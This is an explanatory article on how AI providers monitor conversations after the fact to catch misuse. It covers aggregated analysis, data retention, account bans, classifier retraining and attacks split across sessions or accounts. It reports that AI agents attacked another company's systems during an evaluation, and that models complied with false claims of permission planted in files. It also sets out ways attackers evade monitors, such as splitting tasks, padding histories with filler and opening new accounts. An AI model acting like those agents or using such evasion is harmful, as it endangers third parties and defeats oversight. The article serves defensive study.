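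Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Anthropic's staff also used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, even though the individual conversations had not looked suspicious. The company then banned the accounts.

But Clio is a poor tool for finding one patient attacker. To protect privacy, it discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. If a single reader finds a new way to extract the thief's name, Clio either discards the conversation with its small group or places it among thousands of ordinary chats about detective novels.

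Anthropic still uses the tool, which has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to a note on the company's page for *Clio* (2024). Anthropic has also let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. A researcher now writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. When the categories reveal misuse, the aggregated data go to the company's Safeguards team.

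Anthropic developed a different method for individual users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) described it in February 2025, a few months after Claude became able to operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The request looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know what else the user has been doing.

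A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then write a report on the user's overall activity, assign it a harm level and cite the interactions that support its conclusion. A member of the Safeguards team reads the report and, if the activity looks like a violation, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is useful because the model might have cited only interactions that fit its conclusion.

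The model's instructions include a list of known kinds of harm and a request to flag anything else that looks clearly harmful. The system therefore caught attempts to buy components for explosives, which weren't on the list. A classifier trained only on listed harms might have missed them.

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries with the original interactions, and the staff rated 96% of the summaries as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. These are good results for a model from 2024, but they concern single interactions. If a user's report rests on 200 summaries, about eight would be too inaccurate at that rate. The effect on the report depends on which eight, because the model that writes it never reads the originals. Sumers and colleagues say they measured the precision and recall of the final harm ratings, but they don't publish the figures. Their reviewers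 also started from reports that already looked suspicious, which helps find false alarms but not missed attacks.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes a similar division of labour between models and people. Classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known material flag accounts or conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged content with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find a violation, which may lead to a ban. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal its decisions.

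Context helps most where the wording is ambiguous. A novelist and a person planning an attack may ask the same question about a weapon, but the novelist's earlier messages are probably about the novel. OpenAI doesn't publish how many flags its reviewers examine, how many they dismiss or how often two reviewers disagree, so outsiders can't tell how well the review works.

### Why most flags are false

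The number of flags matters because attacks are rare. Suppose that a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are attacks, and that its offline monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% (all invented figures). The monitor flags 900 attacks and 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless sessions, or 99,990. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is an attack. At five minutes per session, reviewers would need about 8,400 hours to read all the flagged sessions.

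Hu and colleagues' detector had a precision of 95.9% on a test set in which 41.7% of conversations were jailbreaks. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag 921 attacks and about 280,000 harmless sessions in the example, so about one flag in 305 would be correct.

A second check helps enormously if its errors are independent of the first. Suppose it has the same rates and reads only the flagged sessions. It keeps 90% of the 900 attacks, which is 810, and 1% of the 99,990 false alarms, which is about 1,000. Nearly half of the remaining flags are now correct, and reviewers could read them in about 150 hours. In terms of odds, each check multiplies the odds of an attack by

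recall / false positive rate = 0.9 / 0.01 = 90

The odds start at 1 to 9,999. They rise to about 0.009 after one check and 0.81 after two.

However, the two checks together miss 190 attacks instead of 100. Adding a third check with the same rates would leave 729 attacks and only about 10 false alarms, but 271 attacks would be missed. A provider may accept this if it mainly wants to avoid accusing innocent users, but may prefer to read more false alarms if it is looking for the one user building a weapon.

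The two checks are unlikely to make fully independent errors if they read the same text. If the second check keeps 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 10,000 false flags remain alongside the 810 attacks, and only 7.5% of the flags are correct. A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as what the user did afterwards or how the account has behaved over several weeks. OpenAI's reviewers consider this kind of evidence, and Anthropic's reports on a user's overall activity also provide it. Both approaches require the provider to store the conversations.

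### Who may keep the conversations?

In the example, the first check alone would send reviewers nearly 100,000 harmless sessions, some containing medical worries, legal advice or unpublished source code. Users who did nothing wrong therefore lose the most privacy, and they lose more if the monitor flags sessions more readily to catch more attacks.

Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through an interface called the API. By default, OpenAI keeps records for detecting abuse of the API for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. The records can include messages and classifier results. Approved customers can have *zero data retention*, which means OpenAI doesn't store their messages or the model's replies after processing them.

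Consumers usually have less choice. In 2025 the Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic would keep consumer conversations for five years unless users opted out of having them used for training. Anthropic had previously promised to delete them within 30 days, with exceptions such as keeping conversations flagged as violations for up to two years.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also replaced the zero-retention option for its most capable models with a 30-day retention period. It argues that analysing each interaction and deleting it immediately isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Some customers objected. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Palantir demanded irrevocable guarantees of zero retention, Nvidia limited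 Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work with proprietary software.

The security specialists quoted there disagree about who is right. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security considers logging a basic part of security and expects the outcry to fade, as it did over cloud storage. He advises companies that can't accept 30-day retention to run open models on their own machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs thinks providers basically can't build adequate safeguards without logs. Donald McFarlane of Xcape objects that companies still own the data they entrust to a provider, so the provider should use it only for the agreed purpose and keep it no longer than that purpose requires.

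Swift's claim is too strong for an attack that stays within one session. Chat software usually resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, so a real-time monitor can read the session up to that point even if the provider deletes everything afterwards. Without storage, the provider can't use what happens later, have a person check a flag, run an improved detector on last month's conversations or connect one session with another. Swift's argument is much stronger for attacks that only become visible in one of these ways.

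Both companies have since proposed ways to analyse stored conversations without their staff reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the automated system finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but not the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation, for example to appeal against a restriction. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly contrasts this with Anthropic's policy.

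The contrast lasted about two weeks, until Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a comparable system in September. Business customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, and send flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic's employees don't need to review anything. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn and to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. During that time, Anthropic can't use stored conversations to look for misuse by those customers, although it had ended zero retention to do this.

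Giving the review to the customer has advantages: a bank's security team, for example, knows which employees are supposed to be testing software for weaknesses, and may already have permission to see confidential files. But the team also has to deal with the false alarms, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer must provide the staff for this. A bank's reviewers may also have little experience with biological weapons. If the people running the account are the attackers, an alert sent only to them achieves nothing. OpenAI's version handles this case better, because OpenAI receives enough information to decide whether to restrict the account.

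Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic gives no specific argument for 30 days and doesn't say how much recent traffic its new system will analyse. The length of this period matters when an attacker works slowly. If the reader asks about one guest a week, each time in a new session, the seven questions span 42 days, and no 30-day period contains more than five of them. A longer period would catch more such attacks but would also expose more harmless conversations for longer.

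Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI may withdraw it for particular customers and models, after written notice to the customer, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

Aggregated analysis offers another reply to the privacy objection, because analysts who use Clio see only summaries of groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider who adds conversations to the data can make the summaries reveal another person's private information. In tests with invented patients on a local copy of Clio, this attack exposed the medical history in up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and an automated privacy check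 missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Outside auditors of its pilot with researchers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover this kind of attacker, and that publishing summaries gives outsiders a reason and an opportunity to try. Their experiment is good evidence that the filters can fail, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed on the real system, where the outsider would have to get enough conversations into the sample.

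They favour formal guarantees. The best-known kind, *differential privacy*, limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. In its basic form, for every possible set of results S,

P(result in S, with the conversation) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S, without it)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including a conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 10%. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces free text. A guarantee this strict would also prevent the tool from reliably reporting a single attacker, whose conversation is protected like everyone else's. Providers can use aggregated analysis to discover new kinds of misuse, but to find the person responsible they need a system that can examine individual histories. Anthropic's summaries of a single user's activity serve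 that purpose, and the company applies the same access rules to them as to the original conversations.

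## How do offline findings strengthen the real-time defence?

Suppose the detective chatbot has refused twice to name the thief. The reader then asks it to write the thief's obituary. The real-time monitor scores this request below its threshold, so the chatbot writes an obituary that names the thief. The two earlier refusals have put the session in the queue for offline review, which finds the third attempt.

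The publisher can respond in four ways. It can warn the reader or close the account. It can train the classifier on the conversation and on invented variants that ask for a eulogy or a gravestone inscription. It can leave the account open but apply a stricter threshold to this reader. It can also train the chatbot to refuse such requests. A ban or a stricter threshold affects only this reader, while retraining the classifier or the chatbot also protects the plot from other readers who ask for an obituary.

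Reviewers also find conversations that the monitor wrongly blocked, which can become training examples of harmless use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards released with Claude Opus 4, including offline monitors that measure how often attacks get past the real-time classifiers and how often the classifiers block legitimate requests.

The count of successful attacks is probably too low, because an attack that both monitors miss is not counted. Bounty programmes can help because the provider knows that the participants are trying to break its defences. Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it will run its offline monitors on bounty traffic to measure how well they identify people who get past the classifiers.

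### Changing the model or the system around it

Training the chatbot to refuse strengthens the model itself, but it is usually slower than the other three responses, which strengthen the system around the model. Anthropic needs 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though deploying it can take days. Further training could affect the model's answers on any subject, so the provider has to test much more before release. If the monitor includes a probe, the provider may have to retrain that as well, because training the model changes the activations it uses.

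A hardened system is also easier to adjust for particular users. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some classifier actions so they can do legitimate work on sensitive subjects. It still monitors them and can turn the classifiers back on if it finds misuse. A refusal learned in training is much harder to switch off for one laboratory, but it still works when a software bug disables the monitor.

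According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. OpenAI both trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, along with further protections against misuse. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other it tested. This result describes the finished model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attacks found in earlier traffic.

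### What closing an account adds

Closing accounts limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, the monitor flags it with probability f, and the provider closes the account after m flags. A try can also fail without being flagged, for example when the model misunderstands the request, so p and f can add up to less than 1.

Tries that end in neither success nor a flag change nothing, so the calculation can ignore them. Of the remaining tries, a share f/(p + f) are flags. The attacker fails only if the first m of these are all flags, which happens with probability (f/(p + f))^m. The chance of at least one success before the account closes is therefore

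1 − (f/(p + f))^m

With p = 0.001, f = 0.5 and m = 3, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.6%, because the provider closes the account after about six tries on average. An attacker with 1,000 unrestricted tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

When p is much smaller than f, the formula is roughly m · p/f, so a monitor that flags every failed try instead of half of them would only halve the attacker's chance. But if the monitor rarely flags failed tries, account closure loses most of its value. The table uses the same p and m.

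| Share of tries flagged | Chance of success before closure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 87.5% |
| 0% | 100%, given unlimited tries |

People who attacked GPT-5 on Gray Swan's platform were blocked once every four messages on average, so 50% is optimistic for that monitor but not absurd. The lower rows are closer to decomposition, because a reader who asks about one guest at a time may never trigger a flag.

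The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p and f stay the same. Real attackers learn from refusals, which can raise p and lower f with every try. The formula also assumes that the attacker has only one account and that the provider closes it immediately after the last flag. If the account stays open until a reviewer checks the flags, and the attacker sends another 200 variants in that time, the chance of success rises from 0.6% to about 19%.

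One successful attack may not give the attacker everything they need, though. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, so closing the account can still help after the first success. Suppose an attacker has a reliable jailbreak and needs 30 answers. If offline analysis flags each harmful answer with an independent probability of 10%, and the provider closes the account at the third flag, the attacker gets all 30 about 41% of the time. At 20%, this falls to about 4%. An offline monitor that misses four out of five harmful answers can therefore still stop most such projects, provided the review is fast enough to close the account before the attacker has all the answers.

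### Retries and OpenAI's o3 monitor

In the April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) describes a reasoning monitor that can block replies about biological and chemical threats. Red teamers had spent about 1,000 hours trying to obtain dangerous biological information and had marked 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI simulated the monitor's decisions on these conversations and found that it would have missed 4, a recall of 98.7%.

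The conversations already existed, so the red teamers couldn't react to the blocks. If every new variant had the same independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would succeed within 100 tries about 73% of the time. If the account were closed after three flags, the chance would be 3.8%. The chances of a miss (p) and a flag (f) add up to 1 here because the model had already given an unsafe answer in every conversation, so the monitor either caught it or missed it.

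OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation leaves out attackers who try new strategies after a block, so the 98.7% describes the monitor's performance on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI says it relies on additional human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt, but the card gives no figures on how quickly the human monitors respond or how many attackers they catch. OpenAI was also developing classifiers to help it find accounts that repeatedly violate its rules.

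### Blocking one user instead of a whole company

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI may see only that company's account. Closing the account would also cut off the app's harmless users. OpenAI therefore asks developers to include a *safety identifier*, a code that stays the same for each end user, with each request. Developers can compute it from an email address or username in a way that doesn't reveal either.

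OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes several levels of response. If a user may be violating the rules, OpenAI can hold back replies to that user until the replies pass additional checks. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that user's identifier from its models completely. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days.

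The identifiers are optional, but OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation for cybersecurity violations if it doesn't identify its users. When users are identified, OpenAI can instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Organisations with zero data retention also get additional checks on individual requests, which makes sense because OpenAI has less history to examine afterwards.

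An identifier is useful only if it stays with the same person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows developers to send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. These visitors may get a new identifier, and therefore a clean record, by starting a new session.

If an account has recently made many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's automated systems classify as risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request the account sends to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. Risky requests in ChatGPT can lead to checks in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and vice versa. The checks end after a period without enough risky activity, but new risky requests can extend that period.

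This is a practical form of the stricter threshold for one user. The cost rule for blocking explains why a record should matter. Let π be the probability that an exchange completes a harmful task, estimated from the user's history before the monitor reads the exchange. Let L be how many times more likely the text of the exchange is if it is harmful than if it is harmless. With B as the cost of a wrongful block and M as the cost of a missed attack, blocking is cheaper once

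L ≥ (B/M) · (1 − π)/π

Suppose M is nine times B. For a user whose π is one in a thousand, the text has to be 111 times as likely in the harmful case as in the harmless one before the monitor should block. For a user whose record raises π to one in ten, the text only has to be equally likely in both cases (L = 1). The provider can therefore treat the same request from two users differently while giving their interests equal weight. But the calculation depends on an accurate estimate of π, and a record full of false alarms makes that estimate too high.

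### Retraining on a few examples

A new jailbreak wording can work for thousands of users before the provider closes a single account, so the classifier also has to learn to catch it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a classifier can do this from very few examples. The paper assumed that a provider can recognise a successful jailbreak only after delivering the reply, and then has to update the real-time defence.

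Peng and colleagues tested six known attack strategies against three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 2 filtering user messages. They gave the defence one or more successful attacks from each strategy. Another language model summarised the strategy in each of these attacks and wrote similar attacks with different harmful aims. This process, which they call *jailbreak proliferation*, produced up to 1,000 examples per strategy. They then retrained the filter on these examples and harmless messages from WildChat.

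The filter, retrained after one observed example of each strategy, reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) on new attacks of the same kind. It reduced the rate by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) on unfamiliar variants, in which the attacker had changed the disguise or added another trick. The tests used different harmful aims from the observed attacks, so the filter hadn't merely memorised the requests.

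The generated examples contributed much of this improvement. When the filter was retrained on only the observed attacks, the attack success rate averaged about 12% across familiar and unfamiliar variants. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, it was about 1.3%. Generating the attempts with the most capable model instead of the weakest reduced attack success by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

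Peng and colleagues tried four other ways of using the examples, one of which had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks. These patterns reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse on unfamiliar variants. Corll's phrase matching has the same weakness.

The study is good evidence that a classifier can learn quickly from a few attacks, but weaker evidence about sustained attacks. Only one of the six strategies, Crescendo, escalates over several messages, and the main results are averages across all six. The unfamiliar variants also existed before the test, so no attacker had designed them to get past the retrained filter.

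Anthropic later used the same method in a more realistic test. It divided about 16,000 prompts by date, all from people who had attacked an early version of its classifiers. After it trained the classifier on attacks generated from the earlier half, the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The attackers could change tactics over time, but some may have used the same methods in both halves, and they wrote their later attacks against the old classifier, not the retrained one.

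Providers can also use old attacks to test a new classifier before release. Anthropic kept prompts from its bounty programme that had obtained answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Its earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, stopped 93.1% of these prompts, and the version intended for release stopped 98.3%. A provider that reruns old attacks after every update can at least notice if one starts working again.

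### How long a jailbreak stays usable

Until the provider has found and fixed a jailbreak, anybody who knows it can use it. If new jailbreaks appear every T days on average, the provider takes d days to discover each one and r days to fix it, and only one is available at a time, then the share of days with a working jailbreak is

(d + r)/T

With invented values of T = 40, d = 1 and r = 5, this is 15%. If discovery takes 15 days instead of 1, it rises to 50%, even though the repair still takes 5 days. Quick retraining is therefore of limited use if offline analysis finds the attack late.

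Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but responding to attacks that require a new kind of defence can take weeks or months. Its response depends on how widely known and effective the jailbreak is, what the fix would cost, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast doesn't cover jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

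Anthropic looks for jailbreaks through offline monitoring, its bounty programme, and companies it hires to watch public forums and black markets. To use a secret jailbreak for long, an attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists looking for similar methods, which Anthropic considers unlikely. This argument is reasonable for methods that many people could discover, but less so for a well-funded group that uses unusual methods and has no interest in the reward.

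Peng and colleagues point out that fast repair is a poor defence if a single answer can cause great harm. It works better when attackers need long cooperation from the model, or when people first use a new jailbreak for something minor, such as making the model swear. The provider may then be able to fix the weakness before anybody uses it for something worse. Anthropic's argument also depends on the assumption that the most likely attackers need help for weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that somebody might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

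### False flags and wrongful bans

A provider that bans accounts based on their lifetime count of flags will eventually ban many innocent people. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final cascade, a user who sends 20 messages a day gets 3.65 refusals a year on average. If refusals occur at random and the provider closes each account at its third refusal, about 71% of such users would lose their accounts within a year, even if none of them did anything wrong.

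Counting only the refusals within one week reduces this to about 0.3% a year, but it also gives a patient attacker more tries. With the earlier values of p = 0.001 and f = 0.5, an attacker who stops for the week after two flags gets about four tries a week without losing the account, and has a 19% chance of success within a year. A longer period or a lower limit would catch more of these attackers, but also more innocent users.

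A microbiologist may collect several false flags in an afternoon and then look exactly like an attacker to a system that counts flags. If those flags also lead to a stricter threshold, further flags become more likely, which makes the earlier ones seem correct. OpenAI's temporary checks could last a long time for a security researcher whose daily work keeps extending them.

Legitimate users also retry. When OpenAI's systems block an allowed request, OpenAI advises the user to try again with a narrower scope and only the necessary context. A user who follows this advice sends a variant of the blocked request, just as a persistent attacker does. Providers should therefore be careful about treating retries as proof of bad intent, especially when the new version asks for less.

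Human review before a ban prevents some of these mistakes, as does a warning that gives the user a chance to explain. A temporary restriction also does less damage than a permanent one if the provider is wrong. OpenAI's system for developers is worrying in this respect because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If the block was a mistake, the developer would presumably have to give the customer a new identifier, which is what these controls are meant to prevent.

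Developers can help legitimate users without giving up the protection. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the trigger rate of Anthropic's safety classifiers on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with Claude Opus 5, while measures of resistance to attacks changed little. Users with a legitimate need can also apply for an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, though exemptions suit established organisations better than a student or hobbyist who can't easily prove a legitimate purpose.

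### Does retraining only prepare for old attacks?

A classifier trained on past attacks may learn their superficial features. After the obituary incident, the publisher's classifier could start blocking every request that mentions a funeral, including harmless ones, but still let an attacker get the name by asking for the thief's wedding speech.

In Anthropic's test, retraining taught the classifier to stop later attacks but also raised its false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had become more likely to flag biology in general, and expects that training on more harmless advanced biology would largely correct this.

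Peng and colleagues found only a minimal increase in refusals, but they measured it on WildChat, where few people ask about advanced biology. They had also used harmless WildChat messages for retraining, which they acknowledge may have helped the filter do well there. A provider should therefore check refusals separately for the professions that the new training examples are most likely to affect.

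The 15-fold reduction on unfamiliar variants is evidence against narrow overfitting. Anthropic also cites its 2025 study of constitutional classifiers, in which defending against one category of jailbreak helped against categories left out of training. This suggests that classifiers learn something more general than the wording of known attacks. But generalising from one known trick to another is probably easier than generalising to a trick designed to evade the new classifier. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know how the retraining works may be able to exploit it, and Anthropic expects some future methods to get around such measures entirely.

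Reruns of past incidents have a similar limit. OpenAI tested its safeguards on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its AI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. It concluded that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented the incident. Such a test can show that the safeguards would have blocked the recorded actions, but the agents might have tried something else after the first block.

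The loop also determines which attacks the classifier can learn from. If offline analysis detects only openly harmful requests, the new training examples will contain many of these and few careful escalations, so each round of retraining improves the defence where it was already strongest. Bounty reports and outside intelligence provide some attacks that the monitors missed. A provider could also have people review a random sample of sessions without flags, but attacks are so rare that a sample of practical size would usually contain none. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks in 10 million sessions, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 sessions on average to find one attack. This would also intrude on the privacy of the people whose conversations were reviewed.

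## What if the attack is spread over several sessions or accounts?

A running score covers one session and a count of flags covers one account, but the user decides when to start a new session or account. A reader who asks the detective chatbot about one guest per conversation starts each conversation with a score of zero and can still combine the answers. If the publisher counts flags by account, the reader can open another account that has no flags.

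In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much a new session helps an attacker. An expert split each of two harmful projects, one involving a weapon and one involving phishing (stealing passwords with fake messages and websites), into subtasks. Nine models received the subtasks in three ways. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained all the subtasks, 26% when the subtasks followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had a new session. Each figure comes from 360 attempts. Refusals also became a less common reason for failure as the subtasks were spread out.

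An attempt counted as a success if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist, so many successes were incomplete. The effect also varied between models, and splitting the work made no meaningful difference against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

New accounts weaken the threat of a ban in the same way. In the earlier account-closure example, an attacker had a 0.6% chance of success before the third flag closed the account. With n accounts, the chance is

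1 − (1 − 0.006)^n

which is about 45% for 100 accounts. Those accounts allow about 600 tries in total, and 600 tries from one account that never closed would also succeed about 45% of the time. Closing accounts therefore limits this attacker only if new accounts are hard to get. The attacker needs about 167 accounts on average, which would cost $167 at an invented price of $1 each, or about $8,400 at $50 each.

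This calculation applies to repeated attempts. If the attacker instead splits a request into smaller parts, those parts may raise no flags, and the publisher would then have no reason to close any of the accounts.

### What attackers' own logs show

AI coding assistants store records of prompts on their users' machines. Some hackers accidentally exposed such records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected the exposed records from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and published its analysis in August 2026 as *Keep going bro you've got this*.

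The group found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way around safeguards. It doesn't report how often attackers did this, or how many logs and attackers the collection contains. The clearest case is Hephaestus, an attack framework that divided its campaigns among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the full objective. The recovered files contained little or no evidence of a model objecting.

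Many attackers didn't need to split their attack across sessions or accounts, because the model often complied when they claimed to own the target system or described the work as a security competition. Some wrote claims of permission into files that the assistant read in every new session, so those claims carried over even if a monitor's score was reset.

*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasizes task splitting, but without counts the logs can't show that it was the main method. The sample is also skewed towards people careless enough to leave their files exposed. More careful attackers may split their work more often, and people who use a chatbot in a browser may leave no such log.

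Some of the cases are incomplete too. For one credential thief, Talos recovered instruction files and tools but no conversations. For a group of hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency, the recovered conversations don't connect AI to the mining software.

The logs also don't show why somebody started a new session. Programmers with honest projects spread their work over many sessions and files too. One collection of 64 sessions contained signs of both legitimate security consulting and unauthorised attacks. A prompt log records how the assistant replied, but not whether the provider's offline monitor later flagged the account. The logs are good evidence that split attacks happen and can succeed, but not enough to estimate how common such attacks are or how many of them providers eventually catch.

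### Measuring harm when every request looks harmless

Researchers usually test a defence by counting harmful replies, but a decomposition attack can give the attacker everything they need without a single harmful reply. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what the attacker can do with the replies.

Their benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing test to make them more harmful and more difficult. The team kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer it, and small open models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

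The simulated attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The weak model turns the forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, the strong model answers those it doesn't refuse, and the weak model uses the replies to choose an answer to the original question. The benefit to the attacker, called *misuse uplift*, is

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of questions answered correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model answers correctly alone. On easy questions the weak model would succeed anyway and Δ would be close to zero, which is why the benchmark needs hard ones.

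The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly. The jailbreak column gives the result for the best of four methods. Every attack could make up to twelve requests to the strong model per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
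| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition's advantage was largest against GPT-5, which refused nearly all the original questions but answered about 48% of the innocent-looking ones. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so roughly half of GPT-5's 50.6% score could be luck. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out a biological project, so these percentages measure access to knowledge rather than the ability to build a weapon.

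### Keeping the right evidence about a user

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks with Llama Guard 3, which read one request at a time. It could hardly distinguish the parts of a forbidden question from the parts of a permitted one, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each attack raised the AUROC to 0.76 for the split questions and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

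They next gave the monitor a memory for each user that covered all that user's sessions. Keeping only the most recent requests failed when the attacker added filler. If the memory holds 30 requests, an attacker can send 30 harmless ones between each pair of suspicious ones, so the memory never holds two suspicious requests at once. The improved version keeps the 30 requests with the highest individual scores, however old they are, and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86.

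This memory withstood filler fairly well. At 90% recall, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct, whether one request in ten was harmful or only one in 4,000. The other 81% to 87% were wrong. The appendix calls these figures false positive rates, but each is exactly one minus the precision, so they are probably shares of flags, not shares of innocent users. A provider could use such a monitor to choose accounts for review, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

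A language model given a user's entire history can still miss attacks spread over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this approach with a monitor that read each session separately. Both lost about half their recall when the test moved from attacks buried in harmless text to attacks reworded to make the harm harder to recognise within any one session. The full history fitted easily into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so cut-off text didn't cause the failure. A third monitor, which kept only the 50 highest-ranked fragments, was the only one whose recall held up on both sets. The benchmark has just 54 scenarios in each set and used models from a single company, so it supports the general pattern better than any exact ranking. The pattern agrees with studies of single sessions in which surrounding text hid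 the suspicious part.

Isak and Dressman object that nobody can tell in advance which fragments are worth keeping. A question that gets a low score today may turn out next month to be the missing evidence of an attack. In their experiments, a monitor with a compressed memory became less accurate when harmless sessions diluted the attack or when the attacker flooded the history with duplicates.

Their alternative, also called Magnet, keeps a checklist. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. The monitor then records which components a session produced as a row of zeros and ones, c_t, and combines it with the user's record:

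C_t = C_(t−1) OR c_t

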